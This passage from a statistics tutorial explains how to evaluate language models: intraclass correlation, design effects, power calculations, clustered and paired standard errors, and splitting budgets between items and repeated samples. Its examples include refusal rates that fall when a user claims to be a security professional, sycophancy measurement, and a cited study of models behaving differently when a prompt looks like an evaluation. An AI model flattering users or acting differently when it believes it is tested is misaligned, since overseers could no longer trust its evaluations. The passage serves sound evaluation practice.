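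The figure of 870 is rough, even for a claim about these twelve models. Temkit also calculated a 95% interval for the standardised effect of −0.17 by repeatedly resampling whole items. The interval runs from −0.21 to −0.13, about as narrow as 2,400 independent observations would give.

### The same scenarios in both conditions

Each of Temkit's scores was the difference between two conditions for the same item, so the ICC of 0.066 reflects how much that difference varied from item to item, not how hard the items were to judge. This is the variation that matters whenever the same scenarios appear in both conditions.

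To see why, suppose the model refuses one scenario 90% of the time without some treatment and 85% with it, and another scenario 20% of the time without it and 15% with it. The scenarios are very different, but the change is a fall of 5 points in both. Subtracting one condition from the other removes the difference between the scenarios, so B drops out. Two sources of error remain. One is T, the variance of the true effect from scenario to scenario. The other is the chance variation in the two averages, each based on m answers. With c scenarios,

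real variance of the average change = (T + 2W/m) / c

A naive test doesn't use the pairing, so it still includes B:

naive variance = 2(B + W) / (c × m)

Dividing the real variance by the naive one gives

ratio = (1 − ICC) + m × T / (2(B + W))

If the treatment has the same effect in every scenario, T is zero and the ratio is 1 − ICC. This is less than 1, so the naive test is too strict. With an ICC of 0.3, its false-positive rate is about 2% instead of 5%, and it will miss some real effects that a paired test would find. But if the effect varies between scenarios, the second term grows with every extra sample, and the test eventually becomes too lenient.

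The next table shows false-positive rates for an ICC of 0.3 and a refusal rate of about 50%. The average effect is zero in every row. In all rows except the first, the treatment raises refusals in some scenarios and lowers them in others.

| Standard deviation of the effect across scenarios | 20 samples per version | 100 samples per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 2% |
| 5 points | 3% | 7% |
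| 10 points | 6% | 23% |
| 20 points | 20% | 51% |

The naive test becomes too lenient when T exceeds 2B/m. In this example, that means the effect's standard deviation exceeds 8.7 points with 20 samples per version, or 3.9 points with 100.

These are false positives if the claim is about the treatment's average effect across scenarios of this kind, even when the treatment changes the model's behaviour in individual scenarios.

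The earlier test with eight security scenarios is an example. The changes had a standard deviation of about 13 points across scenarios, and each version had 500 answers. The real standard error of the average change was 4.7 points, but the naive test gave 1.1. This is why the p-value rose from 0.000007 to 0.32 when the analysis counted scenarios instead of answers.

The naive test sometimes does little harm, even with thousands of answers. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. Each version answered the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, and a judge model scored the 8,830 answers from 1 to 5. Keough first tested the answers as independent observations, then reported an ICC of 0.171 by prompt, a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. Keough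 therefore warns that the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

That warning applies to the average score across all the answers. It can greatly overstate the problem for comparisons between models, because every model answered the same prompts and differences between prompts largely cancel out. When Keough compared the three generations of Gemini prompt by prompt, the test statistic fell only from 294 to 243, and the p-value was still about 10⁻⁵³. Researchers should check how much a paired difference itself varies before applying a design effect calculated for an average.

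### What makes an effect look larger

Extra samples make an estimate look more certain, but they do not by themselves make it larger. When every scenario has the same number of samples, the average of all the answers equals the average of the scenario averages, and adding samples does not push it up or down. Nadaf likewise notes that with repeated answers the estimate stays the same, while the naive standard error shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats.

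In a second comparison in the AMEL study, Temkit asked whether a history of mostly yes or mostly no answers had a different effect when it agreed with the right answer for the new item. Treating the scores as independent gave a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 20.9 and a p-value below 10⁻⁹². Comparing the averages item by item gave a t-statistic of 3.9, which for 63 items means a p-value of about 0.0002. The standardised effect hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.50.

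Effects do get exaggerated in other ways, and cheap samples make several of them more likely.

**Dividing by the spread of averages.** Researchers often report a standardised effect such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The result depends on which standard deviation they use. In the worked example, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 points, so a difference of 10 points is a standardised effect of 0.20. But if the researcher first averages the 20 answers to each scenario, the averages have a standard deviation of only 29 points, and the same difference becomes an effect of about 0.35. The general formula is

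effect after averaging = original effect / √(ICC + (1 − ICC)/m)

With unlimited samples, the effect would reach 0.37. The effect of 0.20 compares the difference with the variation among single answers, and the effect of 0.35 compares it with the variation among scenarios, so both are valid. The second is larger partly because an average is more reliable than a single answer. The formula in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* puts the reliability of a scenario's score at 0.30 with one sample and 0.90 with 20. Temkit's overall effect of −0.17 also uses scores that average ten repeats, so it is not comparable with an effect calculated from single answers.

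*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* points out that models often give less varied answers than people do, which can make standardised effects artificially large. Suppose a treatment moves both people's and a model's answers by half a point on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation is 1 point for people and 0.25 points for the model, the standardised effect is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model. Reporting the raw difference as well shows that both moved by the same amount.

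If some items have more variants than others, a simple average gives those items more weight. Suppose the researcher with eight security scenarios had written ten wordings of the scenario in which refusals fell by 30 points, and one wording of each of the others. If all ten wordings had the same effect, the average fall over the 17 prompts would be 18 points instead of 5. Simple averaging exaggerates the result whenever researchers write more variants of the items that seem to work. Giving each scenario equal weight would restore the average of 5.

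Uneven clusters also increase the design effect. The m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of observations. For these 17 prompts, m is 6.3, though the average scenario has only about two wordings.

Unequal weights can also be harmless. In Keough's data, 87 combinations of prompt, model and instructions appeared five times each, apparently because runs were repeated after failures. The repeats were spread almost evenly across the three sets of instructions. Counting each combination once changed the average score without special instructions from 2.21 to 2.22. It also increased the measured rise in sycophancy between the first two generations of Gemini from 0.74 to 0.78 points, so the repeats had made the effect look slightly smaller.

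Researchers usually try several wordings before settling on a final prompt, and keeping the wordings that show the largest effects inflates the estimated effect size. Suppose a treatment has no effect on average, but its effect varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher who tries ten wordings and keeps the three with the largest effects will find an average effect of about 11 points, even if each effect is measured without random error.

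Drawing new samples will not reveal this problem, because the three wordings do produce those effects in that model. Collecting a thousand more answers will only make the estimates of the selected effects more precise. To find out whether the treatment works more generally, the researcher needs to test wordings that played no part in the selection. Readers also need to know how many wordings the researcher tried and dropped.

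**Reporting only significant results.** An estimate is significant only if it is large compared with its standard error, so when a study is too small, the significant estimates are mostly ones that chance has made too large. Suppose the true difference in the worked example is 5 points, with 25 scenarios per condition and 20 samples each. The naive test finds a significant difference about 53% of the time. Those significant estimates average about 12 points in size, more than twice the true difference, and about one in six has the wrong sign.

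Correcting for clustering leads to far fewer misleading findings, but those that remain are even more exaggerated. In this design, a difference must be at least 16 points to be significant under a correct test, so the test gives a significant result only about 9% of the time. Those significant estimates average about 20 points.

More samples per scenario would barely help, because most of the error comes from the choice of scenarios. Going from 20 to 100 samples per scenario would reduce the real standard error only from 8.2 to 7.8 points. With 400 scenarios per condition and 20 samples each, the standard error would fall to about 2 points. A correct test would then detect the difference about two-thirds of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 6 points, close to the true value of 5.

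## Planning how many items, wordings and samples to collect

A researcher can calculate how many items a test needs before running it. This requires deciding how small an effect is worth detecting and estimating how much the answers vary between items and within each item.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the planned test would detect with that power.

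With the usual 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. To do so 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Therefore

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

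In the test with eight security scenarios, the standard error of the average change was 4.7 points, so the minimum detectable effect was 13 points, or about 15 after adjusting for having only eight scenarios. If claiming to be a security professional really lowered refusals by 5 points, the test had only about a 15% chance of detecting it, even with 8,000 answers.

### Miller's sample-size formula

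Miller turns this relationship into a formula for the number of questions needed to compare A with B, which can be two models or two versions of a prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the minimum detectable effect. Because it is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many questions.
- ω² is the variance of the true difference between A and B from question to question, called T in the earlier formulas. It is small when A and B find the same questions hard.
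- σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction variances of A and B.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of samples per question. They divide only the prediction variances.

In Miller's first example, each question's score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so there is no prediction variance. With ω² = 1/9 and δ = 0.03, the formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009 = 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference.

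The second example has 198 questions, and the models' answers vary, with σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6. The minimum detectable effect is about 13 points with one sample per question and about 7.5 with ten. Unlimited samples would lower it only to 6.6, because ω² would remain. If new questions cost nothing, adding them would be more efficient than taking more samples, since about 610 questions answered once by each model would match 198 questions answered ten times, with less than a third as many answers.

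Miller's formula is correct, but the numbers used with it contain a small error. They are meant to describe two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, but an ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. With a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the minimum detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

If questions come in families, such as translations of one problem, n counts only independent questions. Miller gives variance formulas that account for such families.

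### The limit on what resampling can do

More samples shrink only the W/K term in the earlier formula for the variance of one model's average score, (B + W/K) / n. They can therefore reduce the variance by at most a fraction W / (B + W), which equals 1 − ICC.

In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty (B = 1/12, W = 1/6), two samples per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds, so the standard error, which is its square root, can fall by at most 42%.

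Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, but Miller shows that this can move the variance into the differences between questions instead of removing it. If a model would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, at temperature zero it always gets that question right, and it always gets a 40% question wrong. In the evenly spread example, B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

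*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two search strategies for models that search the web before answering, using 96 questions and keeping the retrieved documents fixed. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, going from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

### Splitting a budget between items and samples

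New items usually cost more than new samples, because someone has to write and check them. Let a be the cost of adding an item and b the cost of one sample. With n items and K samples of each, the budget is n(a + Kb), and

variance × budget = (B + W/K) × (a + Kb) = Ba + Wb + KBb + Wa/K

Only KBb and Wa/K depend on K. One grows as K increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best number of samples per item:

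K = √( (W/B) × (a/b) )

Suppose a new item costs ten times as much as a sample. With Miller's evenly spread difficulty, W/B is 2, so the best K is √20, or about 4.5. The best K is much lower if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and reports variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. W/B was about 0.28 or 0.34, depending on how the models were combined, so the best K at the same prices is between 1.7 and 1.9.

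The next table shows different ways to allocate a budget equivalent to 3,000 samples. Both standard error columns assume a total variance of 0.25, but the last column uses a W/B of 0.28.

| Samples per item | Items | Total answers | Standard error, evenly spread difficulty | Standard error, W/B as in the programming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
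| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The design with the most answers is the least precise in both columns. The standard error changes slowly near the best K, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough to choose K.

When the same items appear in both conditions, T replaces B in the formula for K. T is often much smaller than B, so repeated samples become more worthwhile. Suppose the researcher with the security scenarios wants 80% power to detect a 5-point change. The refusal rate is about 50%, the ICC is 0.3 (so W = 0.175), and the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios (so T = 0.01).

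| Samples per version | Scenarios needed | Total answers | Cost if a scenario costs ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,131 | 2,262 | 13,572 |
| 5 | 252 | 2,520 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 142 | 2,840 | 4,260 |
| 20 | 87 | 3,480 | 4,350 |
| 100 | 43 | 8,600 | 9,030 |

The best K here is about 13. The test needs at least 32 scenarios no matter how many samples the researcher draws, and a few more in practice because the normal approximation slightly underestimates the number required when there are so few.

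If the claim is only about a fixed list of items, sampling some items more than others can make the estimate more precise. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, describes a two-step method called Neyman allocation. The tester samples every item a few times, then divides the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each item's answers. An item the model gets right half the time (standard deviation 0.5) receives five samples for every three given to an item it gets right 90% of the time (0.3).

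This method can go wrong when the first step takes very few samples per question. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two of its answers will agree 68% of the time, and the question then seems to need no more samples. The tester also must average within each question before averaging across questions, or the heavily sampled questions will count for too much. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) introduces another way to divide a budget between tasks and repeats. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this approach gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

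### Why studies disagree about repeated samples

Zhou and colleagues ran each model five times per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so averaging over runs could remove little randomness. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

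In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompt styles, at a temperature of 0.7. Going from one run to three lowered the average standard error by only 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. They describe this as roughly following a 1/√R law, where R is the number of runs, but that law would lower it by 42%. The mean ICC was 0.68, which also implies a small gain in precision from extra runs.

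Repeating runs seemed to matter a great deal for the rankings. In 10 of 12 single-run leaderboards, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs, so Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend at least two runs. The three-run ranking is also an estimate, though, and some of those pairs may be too close to rank at all. Even with five runs, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard.

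Both results make sense if we distinguish a single model's score from a comparison between models. The uncertainty in a single model's score comes mostly from the choice of questions. When models answer the same questions, much of that uncertainty cancels out of the comparison, but the randomness of each run remains.

Wang measured the noise that remains in such comparisons, using millions of question-level results. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to prediction noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 real software bugs, it was about a sixth of that due to prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per bug would then reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per bug.

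The balance between prediction noise and question noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for ratings or refusals.

Ning and colleagues also compared two conditions on the same questions, but found that adding more questions was the better use of tokens. They used about 34 million tokens on each of three designs.

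| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The questions came from existing benchmarks and cost nothing to write. When new items are free, a is close to zero and the budget formula recommends as few repeats as possible, whatever the variances. Wang's advice is most useful to someone who has already used every question in a benchmark and can buy only samples. (Ning and colleagues matched tokens, not money. Once they counted search fees, they could not tell whether more questions or more answers per search gave better value.)

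A tester who has cheap, suitable items should use them before repeating any. Repeats become worthwhile when new items are expensive or have run out, especially if the test is a comparison on the same items and the model's answers vary a lot.

### Wordings, judges and intervals that get worse with more data

The formulas so far leave out prompt wording and the choice of judge model. Messing measured their effects by running every combination of item, wording, temperature, and judge or model eight times.

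In the safety test, three judge models classified 141 answers to hazardous prompts as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, for 50,760 calls. The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about which particular answers were safe. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double it. Five more repeats would change it by less than 0.1%. (The shares depend on the statistical model, since 94% of the classifications were "safe". A logistic model puts the judges' disagreement at 87%.)

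MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so no judge is needed to score it. Messing gave 200 of its questions to three models, making 72,000 calls in total. In the results, 43% of the variance came from differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject, 21% from differences in which questions were hard for each model, and 20% from randomness between repeats. Only 2% came from wording, including its different effects on the three models.

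That 2% matters more than it looks because it is a share of the variance of a single answer, not of the average. Adding questions reduces the error from the other sources, but not from this one if every question uses the same wording. By Messing's estimates, testing one model with one wording adds a standard error of about 5.4 points, while the sources that average out over the 200 questions add about 2.4. Messing accordingly found that ordinary standard errors on MMLU were 57% too small. The estimate for wording is rough, as it rests on five paraphrases that made little difference for two of the three models. It may also be too low, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may be more alike than paraphrases written by people.

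An error caused by the choice of wording, judge or temperature stays the same size as researchers add items, while the interval narrows, so ordinary intervals can cover the truth less often. Messing simulated a study that used a single randomly chosen wording, judge and temperature. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Averaging over three wordings and allowing for their variation raised coverage to about 52%, adding three judges raised it to 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to about 95%.

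Messing adjusted the variances in this simulation to make each step visible, so its exact percentages do not apply to other tests. In the real data, ordinary intervals covered the average over all the tested settings 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% in the safety test and 49% when models rated how conservative a text was. An ordinary interval can still be right for a narrower claim about one judge using one wording.

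The easiest way to reduce the error from wording is often to draw a different wording for each item, as in the flattery test's 20 scenarios. On Messing's MMLU figures, using a fresh wording for each of the 200 questions instead of one for all would cut this error from 5.4 points to about 0.4. In a comparison, both conditions should use the same wording of each item, so that the wording's effect on difficulty cancels out.

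When a test needs a common set of wordings, the researcher has to decide how many to include. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a cheap model on a large number of wordings, such as 100. The researcher then draws random subsets of each size and finds the smallest size at which the average score nearly always falls within 1 point of the average over all 100. The number needed differed between models and between benchmarks, and a small Llama model gave a safe upper limit for a larger one. One weakness is that the procedure treats the 100 wordings as the whole population. Large subsets agree with the full set partly because they contain most of it, so an answer close to 100 is too low.

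### From a pilot to a simulated experiment

The best way to estimate the variances is to do a small trial run with the same model, settings and kind of item. The researcher can then use these estimates to simulate the full study many times and count how often it would succeed. A formula is enough for a simple comparison with many items, but simulation is safer when the outcome is rare, the items are few or the data have several layers of clustering.

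1. Write down the claim, the planned test and the smallest effect that would matter. The effect found in the pilot is a poor substitute, because chance can easily make it too large.
2. Draw at least 30 items in the same way as for the main study, and collect five samples for each of three wordings in each condition. Messing recommends this as a minimum, and it comes to 450 answers per condition. If items come in families, Miller advises drawing whole families.
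3. Estimate W from the variation among answers to the same prompt. Estimate T from the variation in the effect across items, after subtracting the part due to having few samples, which is 2W/K for a single wording. Estimate the variance due to wording separately.
4. Create an artificial dataset. Give each imaginary item its own refusal rate and its own effect, drawn from distributions with the estimated variances, and set the average effect to the smallest one that matters. Then draw the planned number of yes-or-no answers for each item.
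5. Run the planned test on the artificial data, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Set the average effect to zero but keep its variation between items. The share of significant results is now the false-positive rate, which should be about 5%. If it is much higher, the planned analysis is wrong and more data will not repair it.
7. Try other numbers of items, wordings and samples, and repeat the calculation with larger variances than the pilot suggested.

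Wang tested the estimate of question noise between two models on MATH500, with five samples per question. Without the subtraction in step 3, the typical error was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Step 7 is needed because pilots give imprecise estimates. The effects in the eight security scenarios had a standard deviation of 13 points, so a study would need an estimated 56 or so scenarios to detect a 5-point change. The 95% range for that number is about 24 to 230, because a standard deviation calculated from only eight values is very uncertain.

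Messing compared a 30-item pilot with the full 150-item study from which it was drawn. The pilot's estimate of the variance of the final average was within 6% for one scoring method and 26% too low for the other. The pilot ranked the main sources of variance correctly for both methods. Ning and colleagues used an earlier run with 96 questions to predict the standard errors of their three designs to within 4%.

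Very few repeats can still fail to separate the sources of variance. Ning and colleagues estimated the variances on 48 questions. With two searches per question, 70% of the variance seemed to come from the questions and 17% from the searches. With five searches per question, the shares were 32% and 55%.

### Numbers that give false assurance

The easiest mistake in a power calculation is to enter the number of answers as the sample size. In the earlier example, with 25 scenarios per condition and 20 samples of each, entering 500 answers per condition into a standard calculator gives a minimum detectable effect of 9 points. After allowing for the design effect, the minimum is about 23 points.

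Zhou and colleagues used simulations based on three of their models to test confidence intervals that treated all 495 answers as independent. These intervals contained the average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. They almost always contained the average for the fixed set of 99 problems, because they were about twice as wide as necessary. The number of answers was therefore the wrong sample size for estimating either average.

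Variances from studies of people are also a risky basis for planning sample sizes. Wang points out that researchers usually cannot measure prediction noise separately in these studies, because people remember their earlier answers. The reported standard deviations mostly describe differences between people, which repeated answers from one model don't contain.

In the earlier example, ratings change by half a point, with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 0.25 for the model. The usual formula gives a sample size of about 63 people per condition, but only four of the model's answers. The formula does not determine how many questions the researcher should write, and a study with one question cannot measure how much the effect varies between questions.

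Variances estimated on one language model can be badly wrong for another. In Messing's simulations, using a low-noise model's variances to plan a study of a noisier one, or the reverse, gave errors of 55% to 154% in the predicted variance. The variances were a better guide to what to add more of, giving the wrong choice only 9% to 13% of the time. A pilot on a different model can therefore suggest whether to add items, wordings or judges, but the final sample size should be based on variances from the model under test.

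## Averaging, clustered standard errors and paired comparisons

The simplest way to analyse repeated answers is to average them within each independent unit and then test the averages. If the unit is the scenario, a researcher with 20 scenarios and ten answers to each tests 20 averages instead of 200 answers.

### Averaging first

The p-value of 0.32 for the eight security scenarios came from this method. Each scenario contributed one change in its refusal rate, and a t-test compared the average change with its standard error. When each scenario has several wordings and each wording has several samples, the researcher averages first over the samples for each wording and then over the wordings of each scenario. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, notes that Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, averages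 automatically when a tester asks for several answers per question.

The standard error of the scenario averages accounts for the randomness of the answers. With only a few samples per scenario, the averages scatter more widely, which increases the standard error calculated from them. But the averages alone don't show how much of the scatter comes from the scenarios and how much from the samples, so the researcher should keep the individual answers for planning the next study.

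The usual alternative to averaging is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average effect and the variation between clusters. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows that the two methods give identical tests of the average effect when every cluster has the same number of observations and the data have only one level of clustering. In the paper's simulated data, with 12 clusters of ten observations, both methods gave a t-statistic of 2.68 when each cluster was in only one condition, and 2.51 when every cluster was in both.

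Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, advise against averaging because it loses information and may reduce power. Earlier simulations by the same group had estimated the loss of power at 40% in some designs. McNabb and Murayama repeated those simulations and traced the difference in power to the test used with the mixed model, which is too lenient when there are few clusters. This test detected more real effects but also produced more false positives. With a suitable test, the mixed model's advantage disappeared.

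Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, accept that averaging and multilevel modelling can be equivalent for average effects, but point out that averaging gives too much weight to small clusters when cluster sizes differ. An average of two answers then counts as much as an average of 200.

Averaging can work for yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, although McNabb and Murayama call it unsuitable for them. Miller averages right-or-wrong scores by question, and the t-test requires only that the overall average be roughly normally distributed. A few dozen scenarios with moderate refusal rates usually meet that condition. If refusals are rare, or a handful of scenarios produce nearly all of them, a statistical model designed for yes-or-no data is safer.

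### The clustered standard error by hand

Instead of averaging, the researcher can keep every answer in the dataset and use a clustered standard error. Miller gives the formula

clustered SE = √( naive SE² + S / n² )

- The naive SE is the standard error for n independent answers.
- n is the total number of answers.
- S is the sum of (sᵢ − s̄) × (sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different answers from the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of the two answers, and s̄ is the average of all the scores.

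Each product is positive if both answers lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. When the answers in a cluster are similar, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and S is large. When the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the naive standard error. The sum excludes pairs from different clusters because the method assumes that clusters are independent. The method makes no assumption about the pattern of correlation within a cluster.

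Suppose a model answers four scenarios five times each and refuses 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. If a refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the average is 0.5, so each refusal is 0.5 above the average and each other answer is 0.5 below it. Multiplying the deviations of two answers gives 0.25 if the answers match and −0.25 if they differ.

| Scenario | Refusals | Matching pairs | Differing pairs | Contribution to S |
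|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The naive standard error is √(0.25/20), or 0.112, and its square is 0.0125. S is 12, so S/n² is 12/400, or 0.03. The clustered standard error is √(0.0125 + 0.03), or 0.206. (One version of Miller's formula divides by n − 1 in the naive part, which gives 0.208.)

A quicker calculation gives the same number. The deviations from the overall average add up to 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 in the four scenarios. The squares of these totals sum to 17, and √17/20 is 0.206.

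Averaging first gives a slightly different standard error. The four scenario averages are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.476, and dividing by √4 gives 0.238.

The two results differ because of a correction for the small number of clusters. The overall average comes from the same four scenarios, so it lies closer to them than the true average would, and the deviations look too small. The usual formula for a standard deviation compensates by dividing by three instead of four, but the basic clustered formula doesn't. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, report that the most widely used version of the clustered formula multiplies the variance by

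G(N − 1) / ((G − 1)(N − k))

where G is the number of clusters, N the number of observations and k the number of quantities the regression estimates. For a simple average, k is 1 and the factor is G/(G − 1), here 4/3. Multiplying 0.0425 by 4/3 and taking the square root gives 0.238, exactly the result from the averages. With 100 clusters, the correction would change the standard error by only 0.5%.

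The number of clusters also determines the multiplier for the confidence interval. Four clusters leave three degrees of freedom (the number of clusters minus one), so the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from −26% to 126%, while the naive interval runs from 28% to 72%. The wider interval includes every possible refusal rate. Better methods exist for very few clusters, but four scenarios provide little information about a model's general refusal rate whichever method is used.

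When clusters differ in size, the two approaches can also give different estimates. A clustered standard error leaves the plain average of all the answers unchanged. In the earlier example, where one security scenario had ten wordings and the others had one each, clustering would widen the interval, but the estimated average fall would still be 18 points. Averaging within each scenario first would give an average fall of 5 points.

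### How much clustering matters on real benchmarks

Miller compared the two standard errors on MGSM, the translated mathematics test, and on DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each reading passage. The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size |
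|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Cluster size explains part of the contrast, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. Questions about the same passage also seem to be more alike in DROP than in RACE-H. If all the clusters in a benchmark were the same size, the ratios would imply an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

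MGSM is a test enlarged by adding variants, with each of its 250 problems appearing in ten languages. The translations add information, since the effective sample size of about 700 is well above 250, but further translations would soon add little. If the ICC stayed the same, translating the problems into 100 languages would produce 25,000 questions with an effective sample size of about 870, and no number of languages could raise it above about 890.

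### Paired differences

When both conditions use the same items, the researcher can subtract one score from the other for each item and test the average difference. Suppose the four scenarios above contained no claim about the user's job, and adding a claim that the user is a security professional changes the number of refusals from 5, 4, 1 and 0 to 4, 3, 0 and 0. The refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points in three scenarios and stays the same in the fourth. The average fall is 15 points, with a standard error of 5.

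Treating the two sets of scenario averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 31 points for the same difference, because the large gaps between scenarios A and D would be included in the error. Treating all 40 answers as independent would give 15 points, which makes that test too strict here. The paired interval is still wide, from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 1, because it is based on only four differences.

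The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. If r is the correlation between A's and B's scores across items, then

paired SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction r, the correlation between the two models' scores. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, which would reduce the standard error by 16% to 45%. Without pairing, the same precision would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions. Averaging several samples per question raises r because it reduces the effect of randomness in individual answers.

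Making a comparison more precise doesn't always change which differences are significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. In a single test for any difference among the six models, accounting for the shared questions lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. But five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without pairing, and only three still did after a correction for making 15 comparisons.

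Paired differences need clustering too if the items come in groups. The quick calculation above works with differences in place of scores:

paired clustered SE = √( Σ D² ) / n

For each cluster, D is the sum of how far its items' differences lie from the average difference, and n is the number of items. The correction for the number of clusters applies as before.

Subtracting the two models' scores on each question often removes most of the clustering, but not always. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, grouping the questions into 14 subjects. The median ICC of the differences was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, the median design effect was still 1.88. For two of the pairs, the design effect was 6.7 and 31.5, because one model's lead came mainly from certain subjects. A design effect of 31.5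 makes the standard error 5.6 times as large. That correction is appropriate for a claim that one model is better across academic subjects in general, but unnecessary if the claim is only about those 14 subjects.

All answers to an item should be in one cluster, even when they come from several models. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, analyses 1,680 answers from two versions of a model to only 20 items. It groups both versions' answers to an item in the same cluster. Using a separate cluster for each item and version would double the number of clusters and treat paired answers as unrelated.

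### Items nested in templates

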